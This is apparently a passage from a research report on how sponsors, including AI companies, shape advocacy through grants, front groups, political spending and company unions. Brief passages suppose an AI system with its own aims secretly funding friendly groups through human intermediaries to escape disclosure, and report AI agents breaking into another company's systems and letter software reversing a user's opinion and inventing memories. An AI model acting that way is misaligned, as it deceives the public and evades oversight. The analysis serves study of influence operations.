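The nonprofit in Kenya chose these groups because they belonged to poor women, and its help made that less true, though nobody was trying to take them over. A sponsor with selfish aims could therefore change a group's leadership without installing its own people. But nothing in the trial suggests that the new leaders would share the sponsor's opinions. A farming group in western Kenya also differs in many ways from an American campaign group with a board and a lawyer.

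### The crowding-out rate

Economists use "crowding out" more narrowly to mean the private donations a charity loses when it gets an outside grant. The crowding-out rate is the fall in private donations divided by the grant. If a charity receives a $1,000 grant and its other donors give $500 less, the rate is 50 per cent.

Most of this research is about government grants. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) used tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities, mostly in housing, food and other social services. They estimated a crowding-out rate of about 73 per cent, meaning that a $1,000 grant reduced private donations by about $730.

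| | Effect on the charity |
| --- | --- |
| Government grant | +$1,000 |
| Donations lost because the charity does less fundraising | −$772 |
| Extra donations in direct response to the grant | +$45 |
| Money saved on fundraising | +$137 |
| Net gain | +$410 |

In this estimate, private donations fell because the charity stopped asking for them, not because donors withdrew when the government took over. Andreoni (2019) explains in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* that many charities set a target for the year and stop raising money once they reach it. Watchdogs also mark charities down for spending heavily on fundraising, so managers have another reason to cut it when a grant arrives.

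Other estimates vary widely. Andreoni reports a crowding-out rate close to 100 per cent among more than 13,000 Canadian charities. A study of over 5,000 applications for British lottery grants instead found signs that a grant brought in other income, especially for smaller charities. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined earlier studies and found that a dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in donations in experiments, but 6 cents more in non-experimental data.

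Studies disagree partly because of how researchers measure the effect. After a hurricane, both the government and private donors give more to the Red Cross, so a simple comparison makes it look as if grants attract donations. Many earlier studies did not correct for this bias, but Andreoni and Payne used statistical methods meant to remove it. Laboratory results are hard to apply to ordinary giving because participants usually know exactly how much has come from elsewhere, while ordinary donors often don't know that a charity received a grant. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* reviews the evidence and concludes that crowding out in real life is usually small or incomplete, and sometimes reversed.

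If the higher estimates are right, grants make groups more dependent on their funders than it first appears. Without crowding out, the imaginary tenants' association would get a third of its $150,000 budget from the company. At Andreoni and Payne's rate, its other donations would fall by $36,350, and the company would provide 44 per cent of the remaining $113,650.

This calculation assumes that a company grant works like a government one, which none of these studies tested. People may give less after a government grant because they feel they have already paid through their taxes, a reason that wouldn't apply to a company grant. A government grant can also reassure donors that a charity is good, while a grant from a company with something to gain might put them off. Charities would probably still be tempted to do less fundraising after receiving a company grant.

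None of these rates measures what happens to other groups. If the tenants' association stops asking for donations, a rival might gain its donors. If it spends the grant on a large recruitment drive, the rival might lose members and close. The crowding-out rate could be the same in both cases if the association's donations fell by the same amount.

In *The extent to which government grants to nonprofit organizations crowd-out or crowd-in*, Gayle (2024) models charities that compete for the same donors. When one charity receives a grant, it changes its fundraising spending and its rivals adjust theirs in response, which can affect donations to all of them. Competition also makes the recipient less willing to cut its fundraising, so it loses fewer donations.

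Donors can move between causes as well. *Does Public Funding Discourage or Shift Private Philanthropic Donation?* (Desjacques, 2026) summarizes a study of 19 countries by De Wit, Neumayr, Handy and Wiepking, which found no link between government spending and the total amount people gave. But where governments spent more on health and social protection, more people supported the environment, international aid and culture. A sponsor that gives heavily to one cause might therefore help groups working on others. It's still unclear whether grants from an AI company to friendly groups would take donors away from its critics.

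### Patrons and protest movements

Sociologists have argued for decades about whether wealthy patrons tame protest movements. Jenkins and Eckert (1986), in *Channeling Black Insurgency*, found that foundation grants to the American civil rights movement mostly followed protest instead of starting it, and went largely to moderate, professionally run organizations. A foundation that supports only a movement's moderates can make them more influential within the movement, even if no group changes its views.

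In the 1920s, the NAACP was campaigning against lynching and mob violence. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) argues that the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, used its money to move the organization towards education. She calls this "movement capture".

The example suggests that capture isn't always a disaster. The NAACP's work on education eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools. The NAACP might also have looked for another subject without the Fund's help, since a federal anti-lynching bill had failed in the Senate in 1922. But the good result doesn't show whether the members or the patron chose the subject, or how many people a longer campaign against lynching might have protected.

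Defenders of patronage reply that many groups would not exist without it. People who are poor, sick or in danger often can't pay enough in dues to support an office. Gugerty and Kremer quote the political theorist Michael Walzer, who observes that poorer people often either can't organize at all or form groups that reflect their weakness. The collapse of Ethiopian rights groups after 2009 supports this reply, because many could not replace their foreign funding with local income.

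A group's independence depends largely on whether it could survive without a particular funder. The Garland Fund mattered so much to the NAACP partly because few other foundations would pay for its work. A group with only one funder may have to do what that funder wants or close, while one with five funders that disagree with each other can risk annoying one of them.

### AI-linked grants in 2025 and 2026

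AI companies and investors have funded existing organizations as well as new groups and political committees. The largest open program is the $50 million People-First AI Fund, launched in September 2025 by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits* reports that nearly 3,000 organizations applied for the first awards, and 208 received a total of $40.5 million. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, another $9.5 million completed the first round. In October 2026, the foundation announced $50 million more for 163 nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each.

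The foundation can easily afford to do this again. It has $167 billion in assets, according to a New York Times report relayed by Slashdot in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The two rounds together cost about 0.06 per cent of that. Critics of OpenAI point out in *OpenAI Report Card* that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so it is reasonable to count these grants as money linked to an AI company.

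OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the grants as unrestricted and says recipients can choose any AI product or none. Without earmarks, the foundation lacks the most obvious way to steer a group, but recipients may still be influenced by the hope of another grant next year.

Most recipients probably have little to say about AI regulation, since the 2026 round was for community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. But a group doesn't need expertise to be useful to a sponsor. Bertrand and colleagues report that a homeless shelter in Louisiana wrote to regulators in support of AT&T's merger with T-Mobile. AT&T's foundation had given the shelter money five months before the companies announced the deal, but the letter did not mention the gift. OpenAI could ask hundreds of respected local organizations for similar support, though it may never do so.

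Journalism is more sensitive, because newsrooms report on the company that is paying them. *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (Tofel, 2026) calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. Tofel counts $25 million in cash to newsrooms over the last few years, some of it through two journalism charities that are occasional clients of his, and says this is many times what Microsoft and Google have given. He used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and he accepts that newsrooms need corporate money and does not think they should refuse it. He does not object to how they are using it, but he wants them to be careful.

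*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is also paying for coverage of AI. A newsroom could feel pressure from this donor to write alarming stories, just as it could feel pressure from OpenAI to write reassuring ones.

Large donors also support research groups that examine AI companies. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker. This grant supports the view that patrons can sustain critics, since few members of the public would pay for such an investigation. Stan also reports that the next wave of money for AI safety depends on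 two AI companies selling shares to the public. If so, some critics' budgets will depend on investors placing a high value on the industry those critics examine.

Researchers could test whether the OpenAI grants change what recipients say by comparing winners' later statements on AI with those of applicants who narrowly lost. The foundation turned down more than 2,700 applicants in 2025, and some of them must have come close to winning. If the foundation released its rankings, the comparison would work much like the British lottery study. It might still miss part of the effect, because a rejected group that hopes to apply again has the same reason as a winner to avoid criticizing OpenAI.

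A human client with AI tools could find friendly groups more cheaply than these funders did. For the Mobil Foundation's 1994 budget, staff wrote a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil" for most proposed grants. In one, they wrote that a researcher's findings were generally supportive of the oil industry and could influence regulation. Software could now use public statements and tax filings to draft a similar paragraph about every nonprofit in the country.

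Judging from what human sponsors have done, an AI system with its own aims and enough money could probably select groups in the same way. If it kept its role secret, a group that already agreed with it could still be useful, but the group wouldn't know what might offend it. To make groups careful not to offend it, the AI system would have to give through a person or foundation with recognizable preferences, which journalists could then investigate.

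## New advocacy groups with undisclosed sponsors

A sponsor that can't find a suitable group to fund can start one. The new group has no members, record or reputation, so it has to rely on other people for credibility. But the sponsor chooses its positions from the start, and there are no longtime members or earlier positions to conflict with them.

### How a sponsor builds a group

Suppose a company sells software that decides which health insurance claims to pay, and a state legislature is considering a bill to restrict it. Legislators expect the company to object and will discount what it says. They would listen more closely to patients.

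The company therefore picks a name like Patients for Faster Care, which refers to patients but not to the company's product. It registers a nonprofit or a political committee, which at first consists of a website and a bank account, and pays the group's bills through a law firm or public relations firm.

It then writes to real patient associations and asks them to endorse principles that hardly anyone disputes, such as that insurers should handle claims promptly and fairly. Signing takes little effort, so a busy director might agree after reading one email. The fifth association is easier to recruit than the first because the website already shows four logos. The group can also text members of the public and offer to help them write to their legislators.

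When the legislature holds a hearing, legislators and reporters want to hear from patients. Patients for Faster Care has paid staff to answer the phone, so it may be heard instead of an independent association. If both are heard, the independent association loses less, but it has to explain why patients seem to disagree about the bill.

This kind of sponsor can use AI tools to write the emails and letters, but it still has to persuade real organizations to lend their names because the tools can't supply associations that people already trust.

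### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted children's use of AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from some AI systems. Under both proposals, if voters approved both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would win, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one.

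The two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said in its announcement that it wrote the text, which would require companies to check users' ages and would ban advertising aimed at children. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

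Three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee for the campaign the day before the announcement. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state form that its lawyer Ann O'Leary signed on 22 January, shows that the committee's registered name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who looked up the committee could have learned that OpenAI was its sponsor.

The groups it tried to recruit mostly saw its emails instead. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026) summarizes the San Francisco Standard's investigation of these emails. In February, they described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and mentioned OpenAI only in legally required small print on an attached flyer. After other advocacy groups objected to the measure, OpenAI and Common Sense put it on hold and turned to the legislature. In March, the committee's public relations firms began asking groups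 to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety". These requests did not mention OpenAI even in small print, and neither did the coalition's home page or membership page.

The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organizations. Two of them resigned after learning about OpenAI's role, and a third first heard about it when the Standard called. The other 11 may have known, or may not have minded. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's role before joining and declined. He did not want OpenAI to write its own rules for dealing with children, Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. An unnamed nonprofit leader called the emails "pretty misleading" but did not go as far as calling them lies.

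An organization could agree with all of the principles, which the Standard described as fairly uncontroversial, and still object to joining, because its name would help OpenAI show that child-safety groups supported it when many did not. That month, EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined child-safety and civil-society groups in a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure completely. The groups argued that the measure would lock in overly narrow protections and limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. A legislator could therefore have heard that month from a coalition of children's advocates criticizing OpenAI and from another that OpenAI funded.

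It isn't clear that the coalition influenced any legislators. Its emails listed some Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but the members told the Standard they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill.

OpenAI's concern about chatbot rules and parents' lawsuits is enough to explain the campaign. Some critics suspect that it wants age checks because its chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, a company that sells them.

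Gizmodo asked OpenAI about the coalition but got no reply before publication. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said that groups working on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should not astroturf. It did not mention the coalition, whose emails did not meet this standard. In OpenAI's defense, the company had publicly announced its support for the ballot measure and put its name on the committee's registration. But people who got the March emails had no reason to connect a list of principles with a ballot measure from January.

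Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, looked at the coalition's website and told the Standard that the coalition fitted the classic definition of astroturfing. The member organizations were real, so the deception was about the sponsor. OpenAI also argued about children's safety under its own name. In a letter to Newsom about another California bill, SB 1119, it pointed to ChatGPT's parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

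### Neighbors for Strong Communities

Neighbors for Strong Communities, a nonprofit incorporated in June 2026, recruited individuals instead of organizations. Its co-founder, Tanner Kelly, also founded Influent, the company whose AI software writes the group's letters. The group's website did not name its founders, board or funders.

One of its first campaigns was in Knox County, Tennessee, where residents were arguing about Flock's license-plate cameras, which police use to track vehicles. In July, a stay-at-home mother named Ashley Smith received a text from the group, which she had never heard of, asking her to speak up for the cameras. It offered AI help with writing to officials. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) reports that, according to Smith, the site would supply a draft only if she said she supported the cameras. She instead wrote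 her own email to officials, in which she attacked the campaign.

The text revealed little about who was behind it. The campaign was a "partnership" between the group and Flock. On its website, the group credited Flock with experience in public safety technology and said it had "independently designed and managed" the effort to reach residents. Neither answered Sledge's questions. Flock's participation is therefore well established, but it is unclear how much it paid, if anything.

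In August, the county commission voted to cancel the Flock contract. The vote is weak evidence about whether AI-written letters work, because the campaign may have started too late. The county mayor, Glenn Jacobs, and a commissioner were publicly calling for a halt to the cameras as early as 27 July, according to WIVK's *Jacobs, Thompson Call for Knox County to Halt Flock Camera Deployment* (2026). The letters might have had more effect on undecided officials. At least one of the texts also backfired, reaching an opponent and prompting her to write to the same officials.

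The group next targeted California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. He and 11 other state attorneys general had sued to stop the media company Paramount from taking over Warner Bros. Discovery. The group texted Californians that Paramount might leave the state, along with thousands of jobs, unless Bonta settled.

Rachel Antell, an archival producer who opposed the merger, tried the group's website on 20 August. As she describes in The Contrarian, the site suggested that she write about a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled for money. She typed 14 words thanking Bonta for working to block the merger. The software then drafted a letter in her name urging him to stop opposing the merger. The draft also described a painful memory of looking for work, which Antell had never mentioned.

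Antell could read the draft first, and she did not send it. Other people may have caught similar mistakes. But someone who agreed with the first two sentences and skimmed the rest could easily have sent Bonta an opinion or a memory that wasn't theirs.

Kelly emailed her after she published her account. In *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*, Antell (2026) quotes him as accepting that she had found something that "should not have happened". He said the group had strengthened its safeguards to stop the software from inventing personal details. In the passages she quotes, he does not promise to stop it from reversing people's opinions. He also objected that she had knowingly entered an advocacy campaign and given it a contrary answer to see what would happen.

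When Antell checked again, the survey had closed. The group had removed the Flock campaign from its website and posted no notice advising earlier participants to check their letters. Antell was campaigning against the merger and tested the software only once, so we don't know how often it reversed an opinion. The group could find out by comparing what people typed with the letters they received.

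It's also unclear who paid for the Paramount campaign. Kelly said it was independent of Paramount but would not name its funders. Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* notes that the group denied being "directly funded" by Paramount, which leaves open whether it was funded indirectly. Warner Bros. Discovery denied funding the texts, and Paramount did not comment.

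Kelly said that thousands of real Californians had taken part. Opponents of the merger had more than 5,600 signatures on their own letter, so an official who counted only names might have thought the two sides were about equal. But the opponents had also held rallies, while only a handful of people came to the group's press conference, according to Antell. For now, a sponsor with good software can produce letters more easily than it can get people to attend an event.

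### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Most AI-linked political money goes to organizations that don't claim to be groups of neighbors or parents. A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates, but it has to report its donors. "Dark money" groups, usually nonprofits, can spend on politics without publicly naming their donors.

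The largest AI political network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million that year, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI describes these as personal gifts and says it does not direct the network. Build American AI is a dark-money group connected to Brockman and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

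On the other side, Public First supports candidates who want stronger rules for AI. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms. It lists OpenAI among the donors, while OpenAI says it has made no donations to super PACs. Both may be true, because the total also covers dark-money groups.

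Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked what the super PACs spent. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the main figures, which run to late October:

| Spending or funds | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Both networks, in the primaries | $50.7 million |
| Part of that spent for or against one candidate, Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future, on general election races | $7.4 million |
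| Leading the Future, cash still on hand | $34 million |
| Leading the Future, money routed through new Delaware corporations | over $30 million |

Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill, was running for Congress, and about 42 per cent of the networks' primary spending concerned him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June. The spending may have contributed to his defeat, but it also drew attention to AI. Bores said afterwards that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

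Only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Sledge attributes a change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. A sponsor that mainly wanted candidates' goodwill later would also have reason to spend on those who were likely to win anyway.

The advertisements often had no obvious connection to AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One, from a committee called Think Big, praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. Another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A voter could watch either ad without knowing that the AI industry had paid for it.

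Independent groups are probably better off with money on both sides than on only one, since a group that wants AI regulation now has a wealthy ally. But people may also suspect that group of working for Anthropic, much as OpenAI suspected its critics of working for Musk. A group that disagrees with both companies gets no such help and may have almost no advertising budget.

### Paid influencers

A sponsor can also pay people who already have an audience. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, found that more than 80 influencers on X had likely been paid to promote a series of articles over more than a year. Some articles defended the sale of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns appear to have run through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company.

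Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, but one was labeled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns had links to Innovation Council Action, another dark-money group. The evidence of payment is therefore strong for one post and circumstantial for most of the others. Model Republic is connected to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that frequently criticizes OpenAI, but it has published its data so others can check it.

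Many influencers seem willing to accept undisclosed political sponsorship. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) found that 35 per cent of the TikTok influencers approached in a sting before the midterms agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment.

Influencers, like patient associations, are useful to sponsors because people already trust them. But the sponsor doesn't need to create an organization, and it can hire a different influencer next month. Independent groups lose out if their followers see 80 apparently unconnected people agreeing and conclude that opinion has shifted.

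### Whether front groups change minds

In an experiment for *Astroturfing Global Warming* (2011), Charles Cho and colleagues had some students use websites that resembled those of corporate front groups and cast doubt on humans' role in climate change. Other students used websites that resembled those of real grassroots environmental groups. Afterwards, those who had used the front-group sites were less certain about what causes global warming and about humans' role in it.

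This result is useful to a sponsor that wants to delay a law. Many people will put off a decision if they think the facts are in dispute, so the sponsor doesn't have to convince them that its product is harmless.

We can't tell from the experiment how large the effect would be outside a university. Students are younger and better educated than the public, and some may not have thought much about the subject before. They also read the websites because a researcher asked them to, whereas most people never visit a front group's website. A legislator's staff would probably hear from the other side before deciding anything.

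The comparison also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the kind of author, because the front-group sites differed in both. An oil company might have created just as much doubt by publishing the same arguments under its own name. Measuring the effect of hiding the sponsor would require showing people identical arguments attributed to a company and to a citizens' group.

### What US disclosure rules miss

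American law requires much more disclosure in election campaigns than in other campaigns. For example, when the California coalition was promoting a ballot measure, its flyer carried OpenAI's name in small print. The name disappeared once the coalition was promoting a list of principles, probably because the rules on election advertising no longer applied.

Lobbying rules have a similar gap. Federal law requires lobbyists to register if they are paid to contact members of Congress or senior officials, but it generally doesn't cover a firm paid to get the public to contact them. Some states regulate this, but their rules differ, and a group texting residents about a county contract may face none.

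Nonprofits such as Build American AI don't have to publish their donors. Super PACs do, but the public learns very little about who is on the other side of a transaction if the record shows only the name of a corporation created last month in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that Leading the Future's use of such corporations broke federal election rules. The network did not respond to questions from The Intercept, which published Sledge's analysis.

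Disclosure rules often don't cover influencers who are paid to post about policy. Federal consumer rules require people to disclose that they are paid to recommend a product, which doesn't include an opinion about chip exports. Election rules cover advertisements that a campaign pays a website to run, but they apply much less clearly to payments a person receives for posting. They usually don't apply to a post that mentions no candidate.

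Governments could close some of these gaps by requiring every paid request for an endorsement, letter or post to name the main funder at the top. They could also require groups to name the people behind any corporation that gives them a large sum. The coalition provides some evidence that disclosure would affect who takes part, since two organizations left and Golin refused to join when they learned of OpenAI's involvement. Placement also matters, since people missed OpenAI's name on the February flyer.

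Disclosure would have helped much less with Antell's letter, because the software could still have reversed her opinion even if the website had prominently named its sponsor. Disclosure also doesn't reduce the number of letters or anyone's budget. Bentsen knew exactly what the insurers were doing in 1985, and they still got much of what they wanted.

Naming donors can also hurt independent groups. In 1958, the Supreme Court let the NAACP keep its membership lists from the state of Alabama, because members whose names became public had faced threats and lost their jobs. A rule that exposed the backers of Neighbors for Strong Communities could also expose a person who gives $50 to a group that criticizes their employer. A high threshold, such as naming only donors who provide more than a tenth of a group's budget, would protect most small donors. A sponsor could stay under the threshold by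 splitting its money among eleven companies, so the rule would also have to treat companies with the same owner as one donor.

Fuller disclosure would probably work better against AI companies and their clients than against an AI system acting for itself. This is an inference, since there are no known cases of an AI system doing so. Disclosure forms require the name of a person or an organization, so the AI system would appear under the name of whoever had agreed to hold its money. That person might sign the form honestly, believing that the money came from a rich client who preferred to communicate by email.

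## Paid staff and services in place of members

The campaigns in California and Tennessee competed with independent groups for officials' attention. A sponsored organization can also compete for the people an independent group serves, by helping them so efficiently that they see little reason to run a group of their own.

Suppose 200 delivery drivers have a club that meets monthly. Its volunteer treasurer pursues members' complaints about missing pay, but each case takes three weeks because she also drives full time. The delivery company then opens a free drivers' center with five paid staff. The center corrects most pay errors within two days, sells cheap phone insurance and hires the treasurer, who is good at the work and needs the money.

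The drivers are still free to meet as a club, but attendance falls to a dozen because most of them came about pay errors, which the company's center now handles. The center may serve drivers better than the club did until the company cuts drivers' rates. The center's staff won't organize a protest against their own employer, and the club no longer has enough active members to organize one.

### American company unions

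American employers tried something similar on a large scale in the early twentieth century. They set up and paid for workers' organizations, called company unions, inside their own businesses. Workers usually elected representatives, who discussed complaints and working conditions with managers. Company unions spread after 1915, when John D. Rockefeller Jr. introduced one at the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company. The year before, militia and company guards had attacked a camp of striking miners and their families at Ludlow.

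Many employers created company unions to keep trade unions out, but they also had other reasons. *The Company Union Movement, 1900-1937* (Nelson, 1982) describes how the Boston department store Filene's, which faced no union, created perhaps the first company union because it was growing too large for the owners to know their staff. Federal agencies ordered at least 157 company union plans during and after the First World War. *The employee representation plan movement in the United States, 1913–1935* (Smith and Tennent, 2024) argues that managers also wanted big business to look legitimate to the public.

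The table shows the number of workers covered by company unions alongside trade union membership. The company union figures for 1919 and 1924 come from business surveys reported by Nelson. The 1934 figure comes from business surveys reported in *Company Unions Today* (Dunn, 1935), which also cites the estimate used for 1935. The trade union figures come from *Union Membership in Great Britain and the United States* (Wolman, 1937).

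| Year | Workers covered by company unions | Trade union members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1919 | 391,000 | 4,125,000 |
| 1924 | 1,177,000 | 3,536,000 |
| 1934 | 1,770,000 | 3,609,000 |
| 1935 | about 2,500,000 | 3,889,000 |

The two columns count different things. Trade unionists had joined, whether or not by choice, and most paid dues, whereas a company plan usually covered everyone in the plant, including people who took no interest in it. Dunn was a hostile critic writing for a Communist publisher, but he was right to object when steel companies counted everyone who had voted for a representative as a supporter of the plan.

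Company unions probably explain only a small part of the decline in American trade union membership after the First World War. Between 1919 and 1924, American trade unions lost about 590,000 members while company unions gained about 790,000 workers. But trade unions also shrank in Britain, where company unions were rare. By Wolman's figures, British unions lost nearly half their members between 1920 and 1933, and American unions lost about 40 per cent. Recession and the end of the wartime boom hurt unions in both countries.

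In *The Case for the Company Union*, Kaufman (2000) adds that company unions and trade unions often weren't competing for the same workers. The American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main trade union federation, concentrated on skilled craftsmen, while many company unions covered semi-skilled factory workers whom no trade union was seriously trying to organize.

### What workers got from them

At Colorado Fuel and Iron, the representatives had little influence on wages, but they heard appeals from workers with complaints and got the company to improve working conditions. Foremen lost the power to fire people at will, and many resigned or tried to sabotage the plan.

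Kaufman relies heavily on William Leiserson, a labor arbitrator who sympathized with trade unions. Leiserson had expected little from company unions, but by the late 1920s he thought that less skilled workers had gained more from them than from organized labor. In most of the plans whose reports he had seen, representatives won two-thirds or more of the grievances they took up. That success rate may be misleading because, according to other historians, workers feared reprisals and mostly brought complaints about safe subjects, such as physical working conditions.

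The tire maker Goodyear had one of the strongest company unions. In 1919 its factory manager, Paul Litchfield, helped workers at its plant in Akron, Ohio, set up an Industrial Assembly with an elected House and Senate. A bill that both passed became shop policy if the factory manager signed it. If he vetoed it, the Assembly could appeal to the board of directors.

The Assembly took its work seriously, and its representatives' paid time became expensive. It handled 373 cases in 1923–24 and 448 in a later session. By then, representatives were spending three times as many hours on Assembly work as in 1919. Litchfield, who had repeatedly refused a general wage increase, limited their paid time to 1,500 hours a month, about half of what they had been using. In February 1926 the House voted to stop meeting until he agreed to a more flexible system. The representatives returned two weeks later,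 after managers assured them that the limit was flexible.

Nelson knows of no other "strike" by a company union in the 1920s. The representatives could stop attending meetings, but they had no strike fund and depended on Goodyear to pay for the time they spent representing workers. They had much less to bargain with than a union whose members could stop making tires.

Even so, the Assembly kept many workers' support into the Depression. An AFL union recruited perhaps 5,000 people at the Akron plant in 1933 but had no more than 500 members by the summer of 1935. Goodyear had introduced a six-hour day to share out scarce work, but Litchfield then decided to replace it with an eight-hour day. This meant layoffs, and he ignored the Assembly's protests. Workers went on strike in early 1936, and after five weeks the Assembly was barely functioning. The following year, employees voted by 8,464 to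 3,193 for the independent Rubber Workers union.

### The 1935 ban

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 made it illegal for an employer to "dominate or interfere with the formation or administration of any labor organization" or to give one financial or other support.

Company unions had multiplied after a 1933 law promised workers the right to bargain through representatives they chose. Many employers set them up in a hurry to keep trade unions out. Leiserson, by now in favor of a ban, told Congress that a company can't properly sit on both sides of a wage negotiation. Senator Robert Wagner, who wrote the Act, accepted that company unions had improved personal relations and welfare activities. But he argued that an organization confined to one company could not raise wages across an industry, because competitors could undercut any employer that paid more. Wagner and President Franklin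 Roosevelt believed that higher wages would help end the Depression by giving people more to spend.

Kaufman considers the ban a mistake because it also destroyed company unions that worked well, and he points out that some workers wanted to keep them. Wolman (1936), in *Representation Elections*, counted about 407,000 votes in federal workplace elections from 1933 to 1935, of which only 46.9 per cent were for trade unions.

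That result depends heavily on the car industry, where the ballot asked workers to name a person and let them leave out the person's union. Only 13.6 per cent of votes there counted for a trade union. Wolman chaired the board that ran those elections, and critics said its method hurt the unions. Without the car industry, trade unions got 67.2 per cent of the vote and company plans got 29.4 per cent. But the trade union share probably overstates their support, because most of the other elections took place after a union had complained that an employer would not deal with it. At least a large minority of workers voted for an organization their employer had created, though some may have done so out of fear.

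After the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1937, few company unions lasted into the 1940s. Jacoby explains that some joined national unions and the federal labor board dissolved others. Some became independent unions for workers at a single company. By 1961, unions that were outside the national federations and confined to one employer or one state had 2.6 per cent of American union members, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unaffiliated Local and Single-Employer Unions in the United States, 1961* (1962).

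It's unclear how long company unions would have lasted without the ban. *The Contentious Politics of Industrial Democracy* suggests they might have become permanent if trade unions and their political allies had not challenged them. At Goodyear, the strike ruined the Assembly before the Supreme Court's decision made the ban enforceable.

### Power over jobs, and money

Unlike an outside sponsor, an employer could help a company union by correcting a worker's pay, changing a shift or overruling a foreman. It could also decide who was eligible to be a representative. Dunn found that companies often required as much as a year's service, which gave them time to fire anyone they considered radical. After a machinists' strike at Goodyear, an Assembly committee screened the strikers who wanted their jobs back and gave special attention to "agitators". In 1933, the editor of a car industry journal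 advised employers not to let representatives meet alone, because there was "no control over the issues that they bring up".

Employers usually paid for a company union's rent, printing, secretaries and representatives' time, so workers paid no dues. Some company unions also administered pensions, insurance and sports clubs. An outside sponsor could offer the same funding and services to people it doesn't employ.

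The 1935 Act banned employers' support as well as their control, so the collapse of company unions doesn't show which of the two had kept them going. At two large companies, workers evidently didn't need an official subsidy to keep a local organization. In 1946, 85 per cent of production workers at the chemical company DuPont belonged to independent unions that had started as company unions. At Standard Oil of New Jersey the next year, only 3 per cent of employees had chosen trade union representation. But both employers still controlled workers' jobs and paid for good benefits, so loyalty to the local organizations may not have been the only reason workers kept them.

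An AI company that wanted to win over the delivery drivers could therefore offer them the same insurance, but it could correct their pay only if it employed them or ran the app that paid them. This makes an outside sponsor less useful to workers than a company union was, but also less threatening, because a driver who criticizes the sponsor won't lose shifts.

### From members to professional staff

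Staff have also replaced members in organizations that no employer controlled. In *Associations Without Members*, published in The American Prospect, the political scientist Theda Skocpol argues that Americans once took part in public life through veterans' organizations, women's clubs, fraternal lodges and other large federations with local branches. Members met regularly, elected leaders and often mixed with people from other social classes. One of these federations, the American Legion, helped draft the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for veterans' education.

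From the 1960s, professionals in Washington took over much of this political work. A directory listed about 6,500 national associations in 1958 and almost 23,000 in 1990, but many of the new ones had few or no local branches. The General Federation of Women's Clubs had 826,000 members in 15,168 local clubs in 1955, while the National Organization for Women had about 280,000 members in 800 chapters at its peak in 1993.

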